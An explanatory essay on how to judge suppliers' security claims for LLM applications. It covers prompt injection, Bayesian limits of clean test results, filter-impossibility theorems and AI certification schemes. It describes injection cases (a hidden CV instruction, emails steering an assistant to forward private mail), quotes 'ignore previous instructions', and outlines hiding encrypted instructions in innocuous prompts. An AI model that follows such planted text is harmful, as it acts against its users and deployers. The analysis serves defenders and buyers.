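# Conformance Claims and Evidence for LLM Security Controls

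## What a security claim about an LLM system can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies mostly use LLMs through LLM applications, which are ordinary software that assembles a text for the model (the prompt), runs the model on it and does something with the output. The prompt usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's request, often with documents, web pages or emails that the software has fetched. In many applications the output can also trigger an action, such as a database query or an outgoing message, which is called tool use. An agent is an application that runs the model repeatedly, feeding the result of each action into the next prompt.

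A company buying an LLM application will want to know whether an outsider can make it act against the company's interests. The supplier responds with a security claim, such as that the product "includes protection against prompt injection", and offers some evidence. Both the claim and the evidence can be honest even if the product still has the weakness that worries the buyer, because the same wording can describe claims of very different strength. We need more precise terms to distinguish these claims.

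### Weaknesses and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use. A vulnerability class is a family of such flaws with a common cause. SQL injection, for example, is a class caused by programs that paste whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into a query in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then get the database to run it. Each form that works this way is a separate vulnerability, so repairing one leaves the others open. Programmers can remove the common cause by using parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never treats it as a command.

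Prompt injection looks like the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. David C's December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and instead planted text where the system would read it.

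Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the same fix does not work for it. An LLM has no separate channel for commands, so it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text to continue. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove prompt injection the way parameterised queries remove SQL injection. He advises organisations to manage it as a residual risk, one that remains with the controls in place, and to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" it. This is a technical director's hedged argument from how current models work, but it is still a good reason to examine unqualified claims of protection carefully.

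A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a software-security foundation's widely used list of LLM risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP tied the two terms closely together in 2023 and had widened its account of prompt injection by 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) argues that the two are different and objects to people using one term when they mean the other. Blue41's *prompt injection 101*, from a group at KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others.

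Suppliers can sell defences against either jailbreaks or prompt injection as "prompt-injection protection". When judging such a claim, it helps to keep the terms apart and reserve "prompt injection" for text from an untrusted source that the system follows as an instruction. A jailbreak is carried out by the user, whereas indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, often harms the user. A filter built to catch requests for forbidden content may work well against jailbreaks but do nothing to stop a polite email that asks an assistant to forward an invoice.

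A claim about attacks on an LLM system needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Vassilev and colleagues sort the goals into disrupting the service, manipulating its output to serve the attacker's purpose, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on use. Access ranges from sending queries, to controlling a document that the system will read, to controlling the training data or the model itself. Knowledge ranges from almost nothing to the full internals of the model. Indirect prompt injection requires little access or knowledge, since control of one web page or email may be enough.

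### Controls, and statements about controls

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks. For an LLM application, it might be a filter on incoming text, a restriction on which tools the model can use, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Most of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *security control* refer to safeguards or countermeasures "prescribed" or "designed" to protect a system. These definitions depend on a measure's purpose, so a filter that catches nothing can still meet them.

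A conformance claim is a statement that a system meets a named requirement of a standard, law or policy. The general vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, so the demonstration covers only what was stated.

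A single requirement can cover only a narrow part of a system's security. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements, each at one of three levels of assurance, and OWASP recommends it for procurement, among other uses. Requirement C9.4.3 of version 1.0 is to verify that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself rotate on a defined schedule. A supplier can meet it in full without showing the buyer anything about prompt injection. OWASP also warns that identifiers may change between versions, so a claim to meet "C9.4.3" that omits the version number may later refer to a different requirement.

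Either the supplier or a third party can state that a system meets a requirement. ISO/IEC calls a supplier's own statement a declaration; self-attestation is the plainer name. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who works under the supplier's control still counts as the supplier. Independence gives a reader more reason to believe that the system meets the requirement, but it does not change what the requirement covers. If the requirement is a credential schedule, certification covers only that schedule. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance such statements convey is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

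### Four claims of rising strength

When a supplier writes that a product has a control against some kind of attack, the sentence can mean any of the following:

1. The control exists.
2. The control runs as intended in the deployed system.
3. The control reduces successful attacks by a stated attacker.
4. The vulnerability class is absent.

The first three have rough counterparts in established practice. The assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a general procedure for managing security risk, determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Absence of the class has no counterpart in that list, and it is the only one of the four that is a claim about the system rather than the control.

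A control's existence is easy to show. A line in a configuration file, the code itself or a purchase record is enough, preferably with a version number.

Showing that a control operates requires records from the system customers use, and these should show the control acting on every route it is supposed to cover. Text can reach a model from the user, from retrieved documents and from other software, and a filter on one route leaves the rest open. Another SC Media article sketches an agent that passed its prompt-injection tests and then gave classified files to unauthorised users, because nobody had tested whether the retrieval component enforced each user's permissions. The article recommends putting the system in the situation each rule was written for and checking whether the rule holds. Reading the policy document only confirms that a policy exists. NIST's announcement of the draft of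 *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) likewise rejects checklists and simple pass/fail results as the point of an assessment.

To show that a control reduces successful attacks, a tester must run the same attacks with the control on and with it off, and report the attack success rate for each. This rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, that succeed, and the report must state which. If 40 attempts in 100 succeed without a filter and 10 in 100 succeed with it, the filter has reduced that attacker's success rate. If none succeed either way, the test gives no evidence that the filter helps. The meaning of a result depends heavily on how the report describes the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen, and they want anyone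 who proposes a defence to try to break it as well. A result against a fixed list of old attacks therefore supports a claim only about that list, not about an adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how the control works and changes the attack accordingly.

Claiming that a class of vulnerability is absent requires an argument that covers every possible input, which no finite set of tests can supply. Parameterised queries provide such an argument for SQL injection because they remove its cause. An LLM application can sometimes have one too, even without any control. For example, if a system only ever processes text written by its own developer, an outsider has no way to inject anything. The four claims are ranked by how much assurance they would give, and the last can be true even when the first is false.

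### An invented example: the email assistant

In this invented example, an LLM assistant reads a company's email and can send messages. Its supplier's product sheet lists "prompt-injection protection" as "supported". The entry is based on a filter the supplier has installed and a set of tests it has run. The tests used 300 emails containing injected instructions, 30 from each of ten templates, and the assistant did not send an unauthorised message in any of them.

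Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which an incoming email makes a model built into an email client forward private messages to the attacker, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list. For such systems, David C advises assuming that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. For this assistant, that means anyone who can write to the company might be able to send messages in its name.

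The supplier's evidence establishes that the filter exists, but it is less clear whether the filter runs as intended. The product sheet leaves open whether the 300 emails went through a customer's live installation or a copy in the supplier's laboratory, and whether the filter examines attachments as well as message bodies. Logs could settle both points, but the supplier has shown none.

The test supports a claim about the assistant as a whole, that these 300 emails produced no unauthorised message in that set-up. It does not show that the filter reduces successful attacks, because nobody ran the emails with the filter off. The model might have ignored all ten templates unaided, in which case the filter contributed nothing. The claim is also limited to an attacker who uses ten templates and does not revise them after a failure, and to the harm of sending an unauthorised message. If an injected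 instruction had made the assistant misreport what an email contained, the supplier would have recorded a pass.

A hurried buyer will skip all this and infer that the class is absent, meaning that no email from outside can steer the assistant. Zero failures in 300 tests makes that inference easy to draw, but the result is compatible with a failure rate above zero, and the rate could be higher still if 30 emails from one template count for less than 30 separate tests. The word "supported" adds to the misunderstanding. On a product sheet, it means that the product has the feature, as when a printer supports a paper size. In security assessment, a supported claim is one for which somebody has produced and checked evidence, which is still weaker than a proven claim. Although the supplier has told no lie, the buyer assumes that a feature listed as supported has been backed by checked evidence,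 and treats that evidence as proof.

It would be unfair to ask this supplier to establish the strongest claim by testing. The supplier could either run the comparison it left out or make a weaker claim.

### The order of work for a reviewer

A reviewer should first write down which of the four claims the supplier is making, for which version of the system and against which attacker, because the relevant evidence depends on all three. The next step is to read any certificate or self-attestation for the exact requirement and scope it covers. The reviewer then checks the deployment, since a buyer learns little about a filter from attacks on a system where it is switched off. After that, the reviewer tests the system with attackers who adapt and calculates the highest failure rate consistent with the results. The reviewer then examines the design for protection that holds whatever the model does,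 such as a rule in ordinary code that stops the email assistant from writing to any address outside the company until a person approves. Finally, the reviewer words the result so that a buyer in a hurry cannot mistake it for a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

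## Why evidence for a control does not prove a weakness absent

The supplier of the email assistant can show that the product has a filter by pointing to the filter. To show that no email can steer the assistant, the supplier would have to rule out every email anyone could write, and it tried only 300. An email of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^400 forms. Most are gibberish, but an attacker can send gibberish if it works.

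The size of that number is only part of the difficulty. A pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a random thousand, but the supplier's emails were not a random sample of what an attacker would send, and an attacker who sees one wording fail will try another. The supplier needs a further argument to extend the result to untested emails. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, distinguish two ways of reaching a general conclusion. Deduction derives what follows from a set of premises, so the conclusion is certain if the premises are true. Induction generalises from observations, and the next observation can always overturn the conclusion, as one black swan disproves the rule that all swans are white. Parameterised queries allow a deduction about SQL injection that covers every input, whereas the supplier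 can only generalise from 300 clean emails.

### What an observation can settle

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. He assumes only that people can recognise a bad outcome when it happens, such as the assistant mailing a customer list to a stranger. One such message shows that the system is insecure. If no such message has gone out, the system may be secure, or attackers may not have found the way in yet. Waiting longer does not help, because the owner wants protection that extends into the future. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't show that the password is secure, and they don't refute someone who insists that a thief will guess it one day, because that prediction has no deadline. A prediction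 that an outsider will hijack the assistant by the end of March is testable, because anyone can check on 1 April whether it happened.

A claim that a vulnerability class is absent defines security by what can happen, a definition Herley considers. The definition is safe, because a bad outcome that cannot happen will not happen. But nobody can observe that something is impossible, so the original problem remains.

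Organisations usually work around the problem by listing goals and checking the system against them. Herley grants that this helps, since anyone can observe whether a system meets a listed goal. A conformance claim rests on this kind of observation. It does not show that a system meeting every listed goal will avoid bad outcomes, because an attacker can use a method the list's writers never considered.

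Böhme (2024) argues in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that people often recognise a property as necessary for security only after an attacker has exploited its absence. For example, Google introduced an image-cropping tool in Android 9 in 2018. In 2023 security researchers found that the tool only marked part of the image as cropped and left the data in the file, so a user who had cropped a credit card number out of a picture might have shared the number anyway. A tester who checked that the cropped picture looked right would have passed the tool. Even a mathematical proof covers only the properties its writers thought to state. Böhme illustrates this with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose confidentiality had been proven, but which the Spectre attack broke by measuring execution times.

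When an attack leaves every goal on the list satisfied, people usually respond by adding another goal. Herley thinks this shows that meeting the goals was not the real aim, since otherwise nobody would need to change them.

The argument so far concerns claims that a measure is sufficient, meaning that a system with it will avoid the bad outcome. One successful attack on a system with the measure in place refutes such a claim. No observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary, meaning that every system without it is insecure. A counterexample would be a secure system that lacks the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure.

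Suppose a buyer's policy is to treat any LLM application without an input filter as insecure. A supplier objects that its assistant has no filter and has run for two years without an incident. The buyer can reply that the attack has not come yet, and could say the same after ten years. The supplier might do better to argue from the design, for instance that the assistant cannot send anything, but this is a deduction and the buyer may dispute its premises.

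Claims that a control is sufficient are easy to confuse with claims that it is necessary, because the same evidence fits both. One would expect a hundred filtered systems to have no incidents if filters were sufficient, and also if they were necessary. Herley warns that people come to treat sufficient measures as necessary and then cannot correct the mistake, because new attacks can add a measure to the list of requirements but no observation can remove one. His example is the rule that every account needs its own password. A unique password is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from spreading to others. But if the rule is treated as necessary, a user with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords must memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to learning the first 1,362 places of π. He concludes that people who write such rules get no feedback on whether they work, not that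 the rules are worthless. Likewise, a control's presence in a catalogue of LLM controls is no evidence that systems without it fare worse.

"The filter improves security" is a more modest claim, but Herley finds that it can be just as hard to refute. If customers with the filter suffer as many incidents as customers without it, the seller can reply that the filter is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. The seller can also reply that attackers may have found an easier route, or that the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect an effect. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would probably have to watch millions of users for several years to see a difference. Any of these replies may be true, so the seller needs to state beforehand the conditions under which the filter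 should make a visible difference.

For the email assistant, running the same attacks with the filter on and off would meet this demand, because equal numbers of successful attacks would count against the claim. Vague wording protects a claim from such evidence but removes most of its value. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge", which no counterexample can refute because the speaker can always deny that the person eating sugared porridge is a true Scotsman. A supplier who promises to block all "genuine" prompt injection can likewise deny that any successful attack was genuine.

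### What a clean search is worth

A search that finds no weakness can still be useful evidence that none exists, depending on how likely it was to find one if it was there. For example, a glance around a kitchen is good evidence that it contains no horse, but it could easily miss mice.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a clean test result should lower the estimated probability of a weakness. If 500 of 1,000 systems have a certain weakness, the starting estimate (the prior) for any one system is 50%. A tester searches each system with a method that finds the weakness 30% of the time when it is present. The method finds it in 150 of the vulnerable systems and misses it in 350. The other 500 systems also test clean, because no attack can exploit a weakness they don't have. Of the 850 clean results, 350 (41%) belong to vulnerable systems,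 so a clean result lowers the estimate from 50% to 41%.

With a method that finds the weakness 95% of the time, only 25 vulnerable systems slip through. They make up 25 of 525 clean results, or about 5%. In general, if p is the prior probability that the system is vulnerable and d is the probability that the search would detect the weakness, then

P(vulnerable, given a clean search) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

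The probability that a system was vulnerable before the test matters as much as how well the test searches. If 950 of the 1,000 systems are vulnerable, the weaker method misses 665 of them, and these make up 93% of the 715 clean results. A clean result should therefore lower a reader's estimate that a system is vulnerable only from 95% to 93%.

| Chance that the search finds the weakness if it is there | Left from a prior of 50% | Left from a prior of 95% |
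|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 93% |
| 95% | 5% | 49% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

A search that finds nothing would lower the probability of a weakness from 95% to 5% only if it could detect an existing weakness about 99.7% of the time. Every good search that finds nothing lowers the estimate, but Bayes' rule and Herley agree that it reaches zero only if the search could not have missed the weakness. No search of an LLM system meets that condition.

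Suppliers leave out the detection rate more often than any other figure. A tester can estimate it by running the same search on a system known to be weak, such as a copy of the assistant with the filter off and a model that readily follows injected instructions. If 300 emails expose no weakness there either, the search has little power, and a clean result on the real product is little evidence that the product lacks the weakness. The estimate holds only for weaknesses like those in the copy, and a fixed set of attacks can miss many weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find.

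Repeating a search helps less when the searches are not independent. Nine independent searches, each with a 30% chance of finding the weakness, would together find it about 96% of the time. But another 300 emails from the same ten templates are hardly independent of the first 300, because they will probably miss whatever the first set missed. A search also provides weaker evidence if the supplier has used it to tune the filter. Once the engineers have adjusted the filter until all 300 emails fail, a clean run mostly confirms that they adjusted it to stop those emails.

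An obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior, and the figures of 50% and 95% are unmeasured illustrations. Herley reports the same complaint about risk analysis in general, that security lacks probability estimates for many attacks. He answers that people who justify measures with untestable claims end up judging plausibility subjectively anyway. Writing the prior down at least lets a supplier and a buyer see whether they disagree about the test or started from different beliefs.

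They also need to agree on what "vulnerable" means. If it means having any flaw, the prior for a large program is close to 100% and searching is pointless. A narrower question, such as whether one email from a stranger can make this version of the assistant send a message, gives them something definite to look for.

### Why the prior is high for LLMs

Even well-tested software deserves some suspicion. Böhme argues that we must generally assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, and notes that one contestant at a 2024 hacking contest, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. The makers have since fixed those flaws, but the cause of prompt injection as a class remains, which is a more specific reason to assign a high prior probability to such weaknesses.

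In the NCSC post that contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, David C explains that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores or uses data, and that parameterised queries enforce this difference. He adds that some ARM processors similarly tag each piece of memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. In both cases, an engineer can reason about every possible input without listing them.

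Current LLMs enforce no boundary between the developer's instructions and text from other sources, such as a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, mark untrusted passages or try to detect injected commands. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. These measures may well reduce the number of successful attacks, but they do not justify concluding from 300 clean test results that all other inputs would be handled safely.

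David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the confusion. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

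David C forecasts only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and he describes research on defences as lively. His forecast supports a high prior that today's models are vulnerable, but a new design that separated instructions from data for every input would be a reason to lower it. The comparison with SQL injection is partly encouraging. He says those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had gone without the available protection, and are now rare because developers adopted better defaults. However, developers have no equivalent to adopt for prompt injection.

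Other specialists put the prior at least as high. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), says there are "zero agentic AI systems" that are secure against these attacks. Herley's argument implies that no observation could refute this claim, because nobody can observe that a system is secure. The claim is therefore best read as an expert's prior. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the LLM at their core.

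The NCSC's advice on agents also fits the view that the weakness will persist. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the centre was urging organisations to use sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls. The NCSC also drew separate guidance from a longer report with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US. This guidance covers the question of what would happen if someone manipulated an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC also warns organisations in it never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Measures like these limit the damage when a model follows the wrong instruction, and they would be worth having even if a filter caught most attempts at manipulation.

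David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and advises buyers to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. A supplier who explains how the product works also tells the buyer something about which attacks it will fail to stop.

The prior probability that some text can make the model follow a stranger's instruction is high, but the probability of any particular harm is not necessarily as high. An assistant that needs a person's approval to send anything may be much harder to exploit, even if it is just as easily confused.

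### Formal limits on filtering

The NCSC's argument is informal. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, among other mathematical results on filters, that for some models no fast filter on incoming prompts can block harmful prompts while letting ordinary ones through. Without the second requirement, a filter could succeed by blocking everything. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals during use. This is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of whether it needs a filter too.

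The proof describes an attacker who hides a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary:

1. The attacker starts with a program that writes innocent prompts. It chooses its words partly at random, so a string of random bits lies behind each prompt.
2. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction, which makes it look like random bits, and feeds it to the program in place of the real ones. The program writes a prompt that reads like any other.
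3. The key to the encryption is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of computing time and that extra computers cannot speed up.
4. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

The attacker, however, must be able to set the puzzle quickly. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after each division by n, the product of two secret primes. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a short cut. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 is 4, and 2^4 is 16. The attacker can take this short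 cut because they chose the primes, but a filter given a very large n cannot. The theorem therefore depends on the belief, standard in cryptography but unproven, that such puzzles cannot be solved quickly without the primes.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the output, even though these filters see both the prompt and the answer. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. The measure of harm represents what happens when someone acts on the output, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

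That last condition limits where the result applies. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. For the email assistant, a few lines of code can check whether an outgoing message has a recipient outside the company. It is much harder to check whether a summary misrepresents a long contract, and in that case the theorem is at least a reason to doubt that a filter would work.

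Both theorems state that certain models exist. Ball and colleagues constructed theirs for the proof, and they concede that the behaviour of the model behind the prompt-filter result may be contrived. An ordinary email assistant has no routine for recovering random bits from the wording of a message and solving a puzzle hidden in them. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a thief took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. The precedent is a fair warning, but one case is little evidence of how often contrived weaknesses become real. Their broader conclusion, that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, also goes beyond what a theorem about specially built models can support.

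These results count against a supplier's claim that a fast filter is a complete defence for whatever model the customer puts behind it. If time-lock puzzles exist, that claim is false for some models, so the supplier has to make the case for the model the customer actually uses. The results do not show that a particular filter fails, because they include no attack on the product and no estimate of how often one would succeed. They are also no reason to dismiss a good result from a demanding test.

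## Reading a voluntary certificate or self-assessment

A supplier asked to make the case for its product often sends a certificate. Suppose the maker of the email assistant adds badges for ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, STAR for AI and AIUC-1 to its product sheet. These badges concern different things, though a buyer could easily mistake them for four independent checks of the same thing. Only AIUC-1 includes attacks on the assistant in its assessment.

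### What to ask about any certificate

The same six questions work for every scheme:

1. What did the assessor examine: a company, its management system, a product, or one version of a product?
2. Which requirements did it have to meet, and in which version of the standard?
3. Who carried out the assessment, who chose them, and who paid them?
4. What evidence did they use: documents, live settings, logs, or the results of attacks?
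5. On what date, or over what period, did they look?
6. How long does the result hold, and what would end it sooner?

Asking what was certified is often enough to evaluate the claim. The phrase "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is ambiguous because it can describe a person rather than a company. PECB, which certifies professionals, lets successful applicants call themselves "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor". A supplier that employs two people with this title can honestly advertise a certified team even if no auditor has ever examined the company.

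The last question matters more for LLM applications than for most products because suppliers change them so often. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the AIUC-1 scheme, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. *Response to Consultation* recommends that financial institutions reassess a system after a material change to, among other things, the model or its version, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions or the approval thresholds. A supplier could make several of these changes in a month without changing the badge on its website.

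### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an independent examination gives a reader, and they offer it at two levels. For one of these, reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example that in the auditor's opinion the controls operated effectively in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decision.

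For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and comparing figures or documents, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is false. How much assurance this gives depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

Auditors do not offer absolute assurance, because they examine samples and depend partly on what staff tell them, and because people can make mistakes or collude to get around a control that looked sound on the day. Suppose a company requires a person to approve certain messages before its assistant sends them, and the assistant sent 10,000 of these last year. An auditor picks 25 at random and looks for the approval records. If 1% of the messages went out without approval, the chance that all 25 look fine is 0.99^25, or about 78%. If 10% did, the chance is 0.9^25, or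 about 7%. The auditor would probably discover that staff widely ignore the rule but miss occasional failures, which may be enough for an attacker.

The level of assurance is also separate from the content of the claim. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a filter ran all year without giving any assurance that it stops attacks. A self-assessment may be accurate, but it gives no assurance in the auditor's sense because nobody independent has checked it.

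Certification bodies mostly state that something conforms to a standard and do not use this vocabulary. For this reason, AIUC asks the Financial Stability Board to distinguish certification from assurance. AIUC says certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, whereas assurance about a deployment concerns whether the controls for a particular use are suitably designed and, where relevant, working. Even though it issues certificates itself, AIUC adds that neither term should imply a guarantee of safety.

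### Schemes that examine the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to direct its AI work. Accredited certification bodies, whose competence an outside authority has checked, audit companies against it. According to StartISO's *Maintaining Compliance*, a lesson from an unsigned online course, a certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits 9 to 12 months and 21 to 24 months after certification.

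An auditor visiting the email assistant's maker would look for evidence such as a record listing prompt injection as a risk, a named person responsible for it and a procedure for reviewing the company's response. The company could be certified whether its filter stops nine attacks in ten or only one in ten, provided it followed a sound procedure in deciding to accept the remaining risk. The standard leaves the company to decide what tests its products need. This isn't a defect, but it means the certificate alone supports none of the four claims about the filter, including the claim that it exists.

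A buyer can learn more from the same audit by asking for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has chosen and justifies those it left out. The scope might cover only the research department or a product the buyer does not use.

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a service provider's controls, produced under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its system and controls, and the auditor judges them against general criteria for security and, if the provider chooses, for matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance.

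The reports come in two types. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, which Fini, a seller of AI customer-service agents, puts at six to twelve months. Type II is much more useful for judging a control because it describes what the auditor tested and lists every exception found, even if the overall opinion is favourable.

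Either type covers only the controls that the supplier described. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scope of SOC 2 does not include risks specific to AI agents. A typical report might therefore show that the supplier promptly revokes former employees' passwords but leave out its prompt-injection filter. If the supplier listed the filter as a control, a Type II report could be good evidence that it ran throughout the period. However, the auditor would still check the filter against the supplier's own description, so if that description is "the filter scans all incoming message bodies", a filter that ignores attachments would pass.

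The period the report covers needs checking too. If it ended in March and the supplier moved the assistant to a new model in May, the report describes a system that customers no longer use.

### Schemes built on a list of controls

The requirements in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) concern the AI system itself, so they come closer to answering the buyer's question. OWASP states that the standard is not a governance framework or a risk management method. Its twelve chapters include one on input validation and one on adversarial robustness. Its Level 1 requirements are baseline controls for every AI application. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure, where sophisticated attacks are likely. An assistant that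 reads a company's email would belong at Level 2 or above.

The AISVS project's front page does not mention certification, but OWASP gives its general position in the documentation for another of its standards, on software supply chains. *Assessment and Certification* states that OWASP "does not certify any vendors, verifiers or software". Other firms may offer assessments as long as they do not claim official OWASP certification. The label "OWASP certified" is therefore false. A claim that a product was "assessed against AISVS" may be true, but the buyer still has to find out who assessed it.

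OWASP also says what an outside assessor's report under its supply-chain standard must contain, and the same requirements make sense for AISVS. The report must state the scope, including anything left out, and summarise the findings. The assessor should have enough evidence to show, in a dispute, that the supplier met each verified practice. OWASP recommends an "open book" review, in which auditors have access to developers, source code and documentation. A usable statement about the email assistant might read: "In September 2026 firm X checked version 4.2 against the Level 2 requirements of AISVS 1.0, with full access to the code, and excluded the chapter on training data."

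LRQA, an assurance firm, argues that such a standard fills a gap, because organisations may have AI policies and risk assessments without repeatable proof that their controls withstand attack. The firm has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is a fair description of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove. How far an AISVS assessment fills the gap depends on the requirement, since some checks, such as confirming that credentials rotate on schedule, involve no attack.

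The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, publishes a larger list, the AI Controls Matrix. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with material for assessments and audits. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes the matrix as a framework of controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard.

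STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's programme for showing how a service measures up to the matrix. At Level 1, the supplier fills in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that the questionnaire documents how the service implements the matrix's controls and that a public registry serves as the record. Level 1 is therefore self-attestation, but it has an advantage over a line on a product sheet because the supplier has to answer questions it did not write.

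A supplier can also earn a badge by having software grade its questionnaire, through a service named Valid-AI-ted. When the Alliance introduced this for its older cloud questionnaire, SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that members could submit as often as they liked and that others could correct and resubmit up to ten times. Only the submitter sees the score for each question. This arrangement may well help an honest supplier notice and close a gap. It also lets a supplier reword its answers until they pass, because better wording can look the same as better security when the software grades a questionnaire.

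Level 2 adds assessment by a third party. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists routes through ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 (the general standard for managing information security), both together, or SOC 2. Whichever route the supplier takes, it must also have an AI-CAIQ that has gone through Valid-AI-ted. Two suppliers at Level 2 may have undergone quite different audits, so a buyer should ask which route the supplier took and whether the auditor checked the answers about AI controls or only the management system. The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) calls the designation an initial version, for use while assessment technology develops and a consensus forms.

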